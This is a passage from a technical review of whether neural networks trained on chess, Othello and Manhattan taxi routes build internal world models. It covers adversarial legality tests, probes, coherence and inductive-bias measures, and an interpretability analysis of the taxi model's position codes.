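- **Illegal reply:** the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

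The table gives success rates, in per cent, against three models trained by ordinary next-move prediction. The last column uses random legal moves instead of the familiar openings.

| White's method | 500,000 random games | 10 million random games | 16 million Lichess games | Same Lichess model, after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.4 | 67.3 | 10.7 | 49.5 |
| Most probable | 41.9 | 17.2 | 28.7 | 35.1 |
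| Least probable | 94.6 | 51.6 | about 7 | 37.4 |
| Board error | 88.6 | 54.1 | about 6 | 24.5 |
| Illegal reply | 99.6 | 97.2 | about 39 | 86.4 |

None of the 24 models was sound, although larger training sets made them harder to defeat. The model trained on 10 million random games made legal moves 99.86% of the time in test games, yet the illegal-reply method defeated it in 97% of contests.

The Lichess model looks much safer, but only in games that start from familiar positions. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that learning to predict good moves concentrates a model's probability on a few options and so keeps its games close to familiar positions. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) found a similar effect in networks trained to output the exact position from a list of moves. On human games, accuracy had largely levelled off in networks of about 18 million parameters. On random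 games of the same length, accuracy still differed between designs up to the largest size tested, about 43 million. Testing a network only on human games can therefore overstate how well it tracks the position.

Some of these successes provide little evidence about the board. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the illegal-reply method produced an illegal move in 44.5% of contests and a false end of the game in 50.2%. When White played the Lichess model's most probable moves, only 3% of contests ended with an illegal move and 21% with a false end of the game. About 70% of the games used to train the Lichess model stopped in positions where play could have continued, usually because a player resigned.

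Many of the models trained to spread their probability over all legal moves broke down suddenly after 150 moves, the length of the longest game in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity infer that these models lack an abstract board that is independent of game length. But a network of this type has a separate set of learned values for each place in the sequence, and training never updates the values for places beyond the longest game, so the breakdown could occur even if the model's board were correct. Models built on a different design, LLaMA, were also unsound, but some of them could still produce legal moves past that point. These qualifications affect how one should explain the failures, but a single illegal move is still enough to make a model unsound.

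### From unsound play to an unused board

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board plays no causal role in most of their models. Their first evidence is that the board-error method is weak. If the models chose moves from the decoded board, positions that corrupt this board should produce many illegal moves. The method raised the probe's error rate, but against the model trained on 10 million random games it succeeded only 54% of the time, compared with 67% for random moves.

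The probe may make mistakes that the network does not. On that model, the probe was right on only about 88% of the squares that held a piece or that it labelled as holding one. The method looked for positions where this probe failed, so it may have found positions where the board was merely hard for the probe to decode.

That objection doesn't apply to the jointly trained probes, which were almost perfect. For models trained on 10 million random games, joint training raised the accuracy of the probe at the end of the network from 95.5% to 100.0% over all squares. Yet the models' moves did not improve. The share of legal moves on test games went from 99.86% to 99.85%, and the success rate of the illegal-reply method went from 97.2% to 97.6%.

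Balogh and Jelasity also examined the illegal moves that the board-error method provoked. If the models had misread the board and chosen their moves from that misreading, many of these moves would be legal on the board that the probe decoded. In the most favourable case for their conclusion, a jointly trained Lichess model, only 2.3% were. This follows the table's caption, but the accompanying text describes the figure as the share of moves that are also *illegal* on the decoded board. The caption's definition fits their conclusion. Under the text's definition, 97.7% of the illegal moves would be legal on the decoded board, so a misread board could explain nearly all of them.

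The figure was at most 19.3% for models trained on the three largest sets, but between 25.8% and 57.5% for those trained on 500,000 games, where a wrong board may well have caused a good share of the mistakes. A low figure could mean that the model does not use its board, or that it has the right board but uses it badly when working out which moves are legal, for example by failing to account for a pinned piece (one that cannot legally move because that would expose its king).

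Balogh and Jelasity also compared gradients. The probe and the part of the network that predicts the next move both take the 768 activations of the last layer as input. For each, they calculated the direction in which a small change to those activations would reduce its error fastest. They then measured the cosine distance between the two directions, which is 0 if the directions coincide and 1 if they are at right angles. The average distances ranged from 0.966 to 1.000, and Balogh and Jelasity conclude that decoding the board and predicting the next move rely on independent parts of the activations.

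In 768 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are usually nearly at right angles, with a cosine that typically differs from zero by only about 1/√768, or 0.036. More importantly, the two gradients can be at right angles at the last layer even if the move prediction depends completely on the decoded board at an earlier layer. Suppose that one layer before the end, b and c describe the contents of two squares, and that the last layer keeps b and adds m = b × c, which determines whether a move is legal. At the last layer, the error of the probe for the first square depends only on b and the move prediction's error only on m, so their gradients are exactly at right angles. But changing b one layer earlier would change m, and therefore the predicted move.

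The choice of layer is a serious weakness because all the probes in the study read the last layer, where the network may already have finished using the board. In Othello-GPT, edits that began in earlier layers changed both the probe's board and the moves, but edits confined to the deepest layers changed only the probe's board. *MetaOthello* reports that an intervention worked less well at the eighth layer than at earlier ones and gives a similar explanation, that a change at that layer can alter the output but cannot redo the earlier computation.

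Balogh and Jelasity counted a move as predicted only if a model gave it at least 1% probability, so part of the mismatch between the decoded board and the models' move predictions must come from legal but bad moves. As they point out, predicting the moves of strong players does not require a model to distinguish blunders from illegal moves.

They chose moves that made the probe fail, trained probes jointly and compared gradients, but they never changed the board in a model's activations to see whether its moves changed accordingly, which would test their conclusion most directly. An experiment like the Othello ones would change a piece at a middle layer, repeat the edit in the layers after it, and compare the model's moves with the legal moves on the new board. Without such an experiment on these models, the results support only the narrower claim that errors in the board decoded from the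 last layer do not explain most of the illegal moves by models trained on large sets of games.

### A network that is shown the board

When a chess network receives the board as input, its illegal moves cannot come from errors in tracking the board from move to move. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of about 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's preferred move from a written description of the position. The set-up did not restrict the network to legal moves.

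The researchers removed certain kinds of position from the training data, such as those with three white queens or those where one player has two bishops on squares of the same colour. These can arise only when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece. The researchers then tested the network on these kinds of position and on others unlike any it had seen.

| Positions | Legal moves (%) | Same move as Stockfish's first choice (%) |
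|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| More pieces of one type than normal | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

The network's ability to make legal moves carried over to strange boards much better than its ability to choose good ones. Even in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, about 96% of its moves were legal. It is still unsound by the strict definition, because it made illegal moves in positions where the ordinary rules apply. All four of its illegal moves on the unusual puzzles involved a pinned piece, but that test included 342 positions with a pin, so it usually handled pins correctly.

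The results suggest that a network of this type can learn chess rules that hold well beyond its training data, and that much of the difficulty for move-sequence models may come from having to keep track of the board. But the comparison is loose, because Mészáros and colleagues used a network about three times as large and measured average legality on fixed sets of positions, without an opponent searching for failures. Such a search might expose many more errors.

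The move-sequence models' mistakes are also hard to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity sorted their models' errors by type and treated only two types, trying to move from an empty square and trying to move an opponent's piece, as clear signs of a wrong board. In every model, the most common errors included moving a piece that could not move, perhaps because it was blocked or the king was in check, and breaking more specific rules, such as those on castling or jumping over pieces. These errors could come from a wrong board or from a correct board combined with incomplete rules for what each piece may do.

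## Coherence: behavioural tests that look beyond the next legal move

A model that tracks the position in a game should treat two move sequences alike when they lead to the same position and differently when they lead to different positions. This property, called coherence, is separate from legal play, because a model can make legal moves nearly all the time without tracking the position.

### Legal moves without a board

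In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a variant of Connect-4 to show that a model can almost always choose legal moves while ignoring the game. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full, and lining up four discs does not end the game. The position is just the number of discs in each column, and a move is illegal only if the chosen column is full. Suppose a model picks a column at random, whatever the position. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, its count can be anything from 0 to 1,000, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷ of the positions, or 99.3%. In all of those positions, the model's move is certain to be legal.

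A high legal-move rate is harder to achieve in Othello, where an untrained Othello-GPT chooses an illegal move 93% of the time. It therefore requires some information about the position, but it may not require the whole board. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) sorts illegal Othello moves into six kinds, ordered by how much of the board one has to compute to detect them. For instance, a move to an occupied square is easy to rule out from the list of moves alone.

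Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that accepts exactly the legal moves after every legal sequence also accepts exactly the legal games, since a legal game is one legal move after another. But a model that is nearly perfect on single moves can still be far from the true rules, as the Connect-4 player shows.

Their remedy comes from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. Put simply, if two positions are truly different, some continuation, possibly a long one, is legal from one and illegal from the other. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of Connect-4 boards that have the same legal next moves. The shortest continuation that separates the boards has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves fail to separate them.

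### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues turn this idea into two tests. They count a model as accepting a continuation if it gives every move in the continuation a probability above a threshold of 1%.

The distinction test starts with two sequences, s₁ and s₂, that lead to different positions. Let L₁ and L₂ be the continuations that are legal after each, and A₁ and A₂ the continuations that the model accepts. The true boundary, B, contains the shortest continuations that are legal after s₁ but not after s₂. "Shortest" means that without its last move, the continuation would be legal after both. The model's boundary, B′, contains the shortest continuations that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. Then, with "\" meaning "but not in":

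recall = |B ∩ (A₁ \ A₂)| / |B|

precision = |B′ ∩ (L₁ \ L₂)| / |B′|

Recall is the share of the real differences that the model respects, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

A small example is a Connect-4 board with only a left and a right column, each with room for two discs. One game opens with L (a disc on the left) and another with R. Both columns are legal next moves in both games, so testing only the next move cannot distinguish them. The true boundary consists of three continuations, RR, RLR and LRR. Each adds two discs to the right column, which has room for both only if the game opened with L. Suppose a model makes two mistakes. After R, R, L it accepts another disc on the right, although that column is full, and after R, L it rejects a disc on the right, although that column has room.

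| Continuation | Legal after L | Legal after R | Model accepts after L | Model accepts after R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | yes | no | yes | no |
| RLR | yes | no | yes | yes (mistake) |
| LRR | yes | no | yes | no |
| LR | yes | yes | yes | no (mistake) |

The model separates the two games on RR and LRR but not on RLR, so its recall is 2/3. Its own boundary consists of RR and LR, because it rejects LRR at the second move. Of these two, only RR is a real difference, so its precision is 1/2.

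The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same position, such as LR and RL. There is no true boundary between them, so any continuation the model accepts after one and rejects after the other is an error. A pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. The random Connect-4 player gets a perfect score because it accepts every move after every sequence, but its distinction recall is 0.

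A full game has far too many continuations to check them all, so Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 for each pair of Othello sequences. They used the model's predictions after the first sequence to generate each continuation to the end of the game, and checked whether each move also cleared the threshold after the second sequence.

### Two Othello models

They applied the tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random legal games and one on championship games.

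| Model | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also let the models play whole games with forced detours. With a fixed probability at each move, they replaced the model's choice with another legal move, either a random one or the one the model ranked lowest. The next table gives the share of games with no illegal moves.

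| Model and type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship, random | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Championship, lowest-ranked | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random games, random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random games, lowest-ranked | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The championship model handles detours worse than the 1% column suggests. With a 1% chance of a detour at each of 60 moves, about 55% of games have no detour. If all of those games stayed legal, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the games with a detour contained an illegal move.

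According to Vafa and colleagues, this contrast doesn't show up in older measures because the two models score similarly on them. Their accuracies are similar, with legal first choices about 95% and 99.99% of the time, but their error rates differ by a factor of about 500. At an error rate of 5.17% per move, a model has a 4% chance of making 60 moves without an illegal choice, which is close to the championship model's results with 10% detours. The perfect score without detours may also mean little, because a model that always plays its first choice from the starting position plays the same game every time. The detours may simply have moved the model from that one game into games about as hard for it as those in the ordinary test set.

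The probes rank the two models in the same order. At the best layer, Li and colleagues' non-linear probes got about one square per board wrong for the model trained on random games, six for the championship model and 16 for the untrained network. The championship model's probe closes about half the gap between Garg's floor of 80% accuracy and perfect accuracy. This figure is rough because Garg calculated the floor for random games.

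Probes and behavioural tests both indicate that the model trained on random games tracks the board almost perfectly. They differ on how poorly the championship model tracks it. The probe recovers a rough board from that model, far more accurate than any it recovers from an untrained network, but the compression test scores both networks zero.

Yuan and Søgaard used a simpler test, in which their models generated two moves in a row. For models trained from scratch on the full championship set, the rate of illegal moves rose from 4–6% for one move to 22–28% for two. With the full random set, it rose from below 0.1% to between 2.8% and 5.5%. This second increase is hard to reconcile with the detour results, in which a model trained on random games completed nearly every game legally. The increase may partly reflect how Yuan and Søgaard prompted the models.

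### A missing board or avoided blunders

As in chess, a model trained on expert games has little reason to give a legal but terrible move more than a 1% probability. A low score could therefore mean that the model has lost track of the board, or that it tracks the board and avoids blunders.

Avoiding blunders could explain much of the distinction result. Vafa and colleagues approximated the true boundary with random legal play, so many of the continuations must contain a move that no expert would make. A model that represented the board perfectly but predicted expert play would reject those continuations after both sequences, which would lower its recall. Its precision would also fall, because it would distinguish the two positions by a move that is good after one sequence and bad after the other, even though the move is legal after both.

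The compression result is harder to explain this way. When two openings lead to the same board, the good moves are the same, so a model that predicted expert moves from the board alone would score 1 whatever the threshold. The championship model's score of 0.00 is therefore better evidence of a faulty board than its distinction scores are.

A low pass rate is still weaker evidence than it looks, because a single disagreement is enough to fail a pair. Comparing 30 continuations of 50 moves each after two ten-move openings gives 1,500 chances to disagree. If the model's probabilities fell on opposite sides of the threshold for 0.3% of those moves, independently, it would pass only about 1% of pairs. Small differences are enough, such as a probability of 1.1% after one opening and 0.9% after the other. Some history-dependence might even be correct, because the order of the opening moves may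 reveal something about the players and therefore their next moves.

The 1% threshold therefore affects the two models very differently. With ten legal moves to choose from, a model of random play gives each about 10% and illegal moves almost nothing, so the threshold falls in a wide gap between them. Expert play has no such gap, because the probabilities of legal moves range continuously from likely to negligible. The untrained network is an extreme case. If it spreads its probability almost evenly over 60 squares, each gets about 1.7%, close enough to the threshold for small random differences to produce failures. It scores 0.00 on compression even though it barely responds to the moves.

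*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* criticises the threshold as ad hoc and searches for illegal chess moves without one. Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds in their taxi experiment, the main part of their study. For one model, lowering the threshold from 10% to one in a million raised compression from 0.16 to 0.99 and cut distinction recall from 1.00 to 0.11. They consider the results stable because no threshold gave good scores on every measure. They did not report the same check for Othello, where it would matter most for the championship model.

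One way to avoid the threshold would be to rank the moves. If the championship model tracks the board but avoids blunders, it should rank even its least favoured legal moves above the illegal ones. A model can learn to distinguish bad moves from illegal ones by training on good play. Mészáros and colleagues followed a chess network as it trained on a strong engine's choices. The network first learned to produce one legal move, and later gave all the legal moves higher probabilities. However, that network received the board as input, so the result doesn't show that the championship model learned the same distinction.

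The championship model's first choice is illegal in 5% of ordinary championship positions, which avoiding blunders can't explain either. Together with the six wrong squares per board, this suggests its board is inaccurate, though the compression score exaggerates the inaccuracy.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that models learn more of the underlying structure from random games than from real ones. In Othello, the amount of data could explain the difference instead, since Li and colleagues had about 112,000 championship games for training and 20 million random ones. When Yuan and Søgaard trained models from scratch on 200,000 random games, the models chose illegal moves 14% to 21% of the time, far more often than models trained on the smaller championship set. That comparison somewhat favours the championship models, because each model was tested on the kind of games it had trained on. Still,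 neither it nor a similar comparison in chess suggests that random games teach the rules faster. The chess models were trained on 500,000 games of each kind, and an opponent playing random legal moves beat the model trained on random games 95% of the time and the one trained on high-quality games 82% of the time.

### Testing what a network learns next

A different behavioural test does without move probabilities altogether. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give a trained network a small new task and examine how it generalises. If the network organises games by their boards, it should carry an answer it has learned for one sequence over to any other sequence that reaches the same board. The test measures the network's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data permit many. It has four steps:

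1. Give every board a label, 0 or 1, at random, so that sequences leading to the same board always share a label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences, meaning that training continues on the new task from the weights the network already has.
3. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Give all the copies the same unseen sequences and compare their answers for pairs of sequences.

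There is no correct answer for a board that was absent from the fine-tuning data, so the test doesn't measure accuracy. It uses two scores:

R-IB = P(same answer | same board)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different boards)

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same answer for equal boards, and D-IB measures whether it gives different answers for different boards. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On the natural reading of that scale, an R-IB of 0.70 means that the copies gave the same answer for 85% of pairs with equal boards, since coin tosses would agree on 50%. A network that gave the same answer to everything would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.

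Two randomly chosen Othello openings almost never reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could do well just by comparing which squares had been played. Vafa and colleagues therefore used 210 ten-move openings that all contain the same ten moves in different orders, along with the shorter sequences that begin them.

They tested five designs: the transformer (used in Othello-GPT), two older recurrent networks (the RNN and the LSTM), and the newer Mamba and Mamba-2. After the networks were pretrained on Othello games, each one's first choice of move was legal at least 99.2% of the time. The last column of the table shows results from a separate task, in which the networks were trained to identify whether black or white has more discs. In each cell, the first number is for a network that started from random weights and the second is for a pretrained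 one.

| Design | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on majority task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 75.5 → 79.2 |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 78.6 → 90.1 |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75.4 → 95.6 |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 81.6 → 93.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82.1 → 97.0 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the pretrained networks have only a weak bias towards the board, although they play legally. Pretraining made four of the five designs, all but the transformer, more consistent on equal boards, but it made all five worse at telling boards apart.

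The untrained networks' scores cast doubt on this reading, because an untrained transformer has learned nothing about Othello yet matches or beats the pretrained one on both measures. The choice of sequences may partly explain this. Every move adds a disc, so sequences of different lengths always lead to different boards. The 210 openings and their beginnings cover ten lengths, so about nine in ten random pairs differ in length. A network could tell those boards apart by counting moves.

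D-IB also penalises a sensible way of generalising. It is highest when the answers for two different boards are unrelated, even if the boards differ by one disc. A network that represented the board square by square, as the linear probes suggest Othello-GPT does, would tend to give similar boards similar answers, so it could record the board perfectly and still get a low D-IB. The general version of the test lets the experimenter restrict which functions count as natural, for example to smooth ones, but Vafa and colleagues allowed every possible labelling for Othello.

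The majority task is one of three tests of whether the scores predict useful learning. In the other two, the network predicts whether the top or bottom half of the board has more black discs, and whether black has more discs along the edges. Pretraining improved accuracy for every design on every task. The transformer's accuracy rose from 85.5% to 96.5% on the top-or-bottom task and from 96.7% to 99.6% on the edge task.

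Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better inductive-bias scores did better on these tasks. They combine the scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and give its correlations with accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes, but all three are negative, so networks with better scores did worse. The untrained RNN accounts for part of this, because its D-IB of 0.99 makes its ratio very large, but the correlations are still between about −0.4 and −0.6 without it. On this evidence, the combined score does not measure how well a network can use the board for new tasks.

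### Positions with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues propose that the networks generalise by legal moves rather than by board, so that two different boards count as similar if they permit the same next moves. This would fit the training, which rewards a network for predicting the next move and not for representing any further detail about the board.

Vafa and colleagues' first piece of evidence is a reconstruction experiment. They fine-tuned pretrained networks to output the whole board, then checked whether every square matched the true board and whether the legal moves matched. The Mamba networks often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on these incorrect boards were frequently the same as those on the true board. Vafa and colleagues infer that the networks recover "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

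Such errors are possible because many discs don't affect which moves are legal next. Suppose four squares in a row are "mine", "mine", "yours", "empty". The empty square is a legal move because it traps the opposing disc against the disc next to it. The move is still legal if the model misreads the first disc as "yours". But that disc could matter several moves later, so a model that makes such errors could have an excellent legal-move rate and do badly on distinction.

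For their second piece of evidence, they split D-IB into two parts, one for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and one for pairs whose legal moves differ.

| Pretrained design | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All five networks were more likely to give two boards the same answer if the boards had the same legal moves, and Vafa and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant for every network. However, boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common and are more likely to come from the same stage of the game, so a network that simply gave similar boards similar answers would show a difference too. Comparing pairs of boards that differ by the same number of discs would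 help to separate the two explanations.

A network that groups boards by their legal moves can still represent the rest of the board. Among boards with the same legal moves, the scores are around 0.5, whereas a network that couldn't tell them apart would score zero. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that a network trained on taxi routes represents intersections with the same legal turns similarly, but a simple decoder can still tell nearly all of them apart.

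### Whether later learning reveals present knowledge

Vafa and colleagues present their test as a study of how the network learns, rather than of what a fixed network does. Fine-tuning changes the network, so the scores depend on what is easy to learn from its starting point as well as on what its activations contained beforehand.

The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. With 10 labelled examples, the pretrained transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36. With 500 examples, the figures were 0.58 and 0.85. The pretrained network was the same in both cases, so neither pair of scores can directly measure what it represented before fine-tuning.

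A network could also represent the board in layers that a new task makes little use of. In Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT, the non-linear probe's error rose from 1.7% after the seventh layer to 4.6% after the eighth and last, where the activations feed directly into the move prediction. New tasks usually take their answers from the last layer, so fine-tuning may build more easily on information about legal moves than on the board representation in earlier layers.

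A poor score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the board. A good score is more informative, provided that an untrained network of the same design does clearly worse. The pretrained transformer's 20-point lead on the majority task is good evidence that pretraining gave it information about who owns the discs, or most of the computation needed to obtain that information.

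*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) supports a link between representation and later learning with Rubik's cube experiments that measure the representation directly. Linear probes decoded the cube's state more accurately from networks that had first learned to predict it than from networks with standard training. Edits to the represented state also more often changed these networks' moves as intended, which suggests that they relied on it more.

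## A faithful map behind incoherent routes: the Manhattan taxi model

The compression and distinction scores for Othello came from a study that was mainly about taxi rides. Vafa and colleagues trained move-sequence models on directions through Manhattan. The "world model" in this case is the street map, a record of the intersections and where each street leads. They concluded from the same tests that the models had not learned this map. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of one of these models and found an accurate map. The taxi model is therefore a rare case in which researchers have traced failures on these tests to their internal causes.

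### The map implied by the routes

The real map has 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence lists an origin, a destination, a series of moves that are each in one of eight compass directions, and a marker that ends the ride. The sequence leaves out the intersections in between, so the model has to infer the taxi's position from the moves, much as Othello-GPT has to infer the board.

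Vafa and colleagues trained separate models on shortest routes, on shortest routes under randomly varied traffic, and on random walks. The last two columns of the table give the share of valid rides when random legal turns replaced 10% or 75% of the model's choices.

| Training rides | Legal first choices | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | 10% detours | 75% detours |
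|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes, varied traffic | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The random-walk model did best, but it still failed half of the compression tests. When the detours used its lowest-ranked legal turns, it completed only 51% of rides at a 75% detour rate.

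To visualise the problem, Vafa and colleagues had the model generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, and a program traced each route on the real map. Whenever a route took a turn that did not exist, the program drew a new street, ending it wherever the program could then follow the most remaining moves. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. For comparison, the researchers mislabelled random moves in correct routes at the model's error rate, and these routes produced a map much closer to the real one.

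The researchers who trained the Manhattan taxi models concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) presented the result to the public in similar terms.

However, the comparison covers only one kind of error. If a route has one mislabelled move, the rest still fits the streets around the taxi's true position, so the program can usually continue by drawing a short link to the next intersection. If the model's estimate of the taxi's position were wrong, its later moves would fit streets somewhere else, and the program might have to draw a much longer false street to get there. A model with a correct map could therefore produce a badly distorted reconstruction if its position estimate was sometimes wrong.

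### Finding the map in the activations

Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk model, which has 48 layers and produces 1,600 activations per layer for each move. For every intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave a direction that can be called the intersection's position code. They then decoded the taxi's position in new rides by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections.

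To find out whether the model uses these codes, they made it choose a turn as if the taxi were elsewhere:

1. Pick two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the same destination but in different directions. For example, the destination might be north of X and east of T.
2. Give the model a ride that has just reached X.
3. At layer 11, subtract the position code of X and add that of T.
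4. Check whether the model now chooses east instead of north.

The model chose the predicted move in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% when the edit used the codes of random intersections. In a larger set of scenes, 94% of the intersections tested passed more than half the time, and 99.3% passed at least once. These results show that position codes can determine a turn, but the rides were only one move long, so the test doesn't measure how well the codes work later in a ride.

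Beckmann and colleagues also tested in two ways whether the model's map includes streets. In the steering test, they inserted one intersection's code, gave the model a move, and recorded which of 4,516 position codes grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In the probing test, they trained one linear probe per compass direction to predict the code of the intersection that a move in that direction would reach. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training, even though the taxi had not taken many of those moves.

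Neither test is conclusive. The position codes also record latitude and longitude, so a probe for "north" may have partly learned a general northward shift that the model never computes. The steering test avoids this problem because the model does the computing, but its results vary oddly between models. In two smaller random-walk models that drive better, the correct intersection was in the top five only 39.7% and 17.5% of the time, although the probes scored 81.9% and 94.8%. Beckmann and colleagues trust the probes more because the steering test uses an artificial ride with only one earlier position. The evidence for streets is good in the main model, where both tests agree, but weaker than the evidence for intersections.

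### Locating the taxi

The model keeps track of the taxi by updating from its recent positions, without retracing the whole ride from the origin. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the position codes from all earlier moves in rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy of decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they kept the codes for the last six positions, accuracy was 91.7%.

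The model depends on another signal, called the goal compass, to head for its destination. Removing this signal left at least 99.5% of moves legal but cut the share of the most distant destinations the model reached from 94% to 23%.

They trace the illegal turns to errors in locating the taxi, which arise because the position codes overlap. The cosine similarity between a code and its nearest neighbour averages 0.67. The model has thousands of codes, but 90% of the variation among them lies in 244 dimensions, too few for every code to be at right angles to the rest. Packing more codes into a space than it has dimensions is called superposition.

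If the activations contain the correct code at strength w, the neighbouring code registers at 0.67w even without noise. Random noise can then make the neighbour the strongest by raising its reading just over 0.33w relative to the correct code's. For an unrelated code, with a similarity of 0.08, the relative increase would have to exceed 0.92w.

| Strength of the correct code | Noise needed for the neighbour to win | Noise needed for an unrelated code to win |
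|---|---|---|
| 360 (typical of harmless slips) | 119 | 331 |
| 171 (typical of the worst failures) | 56 | 157 |

If the signal is moderately weak, the model can confuse the taxi's intersection with a similar one, and if it is very weak, the model can act as if the taxi were somewhere unrelated.

The signal is weakest when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination. This combination was rare in training, because the random walks typically started only nine moves from where they ended. The rides used to reconstruct the map typically started 32 moves from their destination. Beckmann and colleagues generated similar rides and examined positions with at least 60 moves behind them and 20 still to go. These made up 5.4% of all positions, compared with 0.1% in ordinary rides, but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal turns.

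Replacing a near destination with a far one, while keeping everything else the same, weakened the signal for the current position in about 87% of cases. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the model learned this adjustment but do not know what purpose it serves.

Interventions support their account of the errors. Weakening the correct code and adding noise made the model choose illegal turns at positions where it had chosen legal ones. At positions where it was about to make an illegal turn, clearing the noise among the position codes cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. In the detour test, random edits of the same size cut it by at most 9%.

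### Harmless mistakes

Most of these slips do not lead to an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar codes. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns and found that 91% of the codes were closer to their own group's average than to any other's. Confusing two intersections from the same group does not make the next turn illegal, and the model can then use its recent positions to correct the mistake. In a sample of difficult rides, the wrong code was strongest at 1.5% of steps, and the right one returned within five moves about two-thirds of the time.

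The grouping may have begun as an easy way to predict legal turns, rather than as a protection against errors, and persisted because it also limits the damage from errors. Beckmann and colleagues also followed a smaller model through its training. After 3,000 steps, they could read the complete set of legal turns from the codes of 98% of intersections, but could reliably identify only 22% of the intersections themselves.

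### Detours and compression reconsidered

This account changes how the detour results should be interpreted. A single forced turn weakened the position signal no more than a turn the model had chosen. But repeated forced turns kept the taxi far from its destination late in the ride, where the signal is weak.

The compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and are headed for the same destination. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 such pairs, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the model's activations gave the correct intersection at the end of both routes, so the failures could not come from the model placing the taxi at two different intersections at that point. The researchers suspected that the test's continuations were simply hard rides, so they kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination.

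| Moves to the destination | Median length of continuation | Illegal turns per 1,000 moves | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

Longer continuations offer more chances to fail, which can explain at most part of the decline. In the last three rows, their length barely changes while compression falls from 0.700 to 0.167. This is good evidence that the score depends heavily on the difficulty of the ride.

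The model is still incoherent in the behavioural sense, because it accepts different continuations after equivalent routes, but this does not imply that its map is incoherent. A high compression score can also mislead, because a model may accept the same wrong continuations after both routes. Early in training, the smaller model scored 0.404 on compression when only 1.8% of its rides avoided illegal turns.

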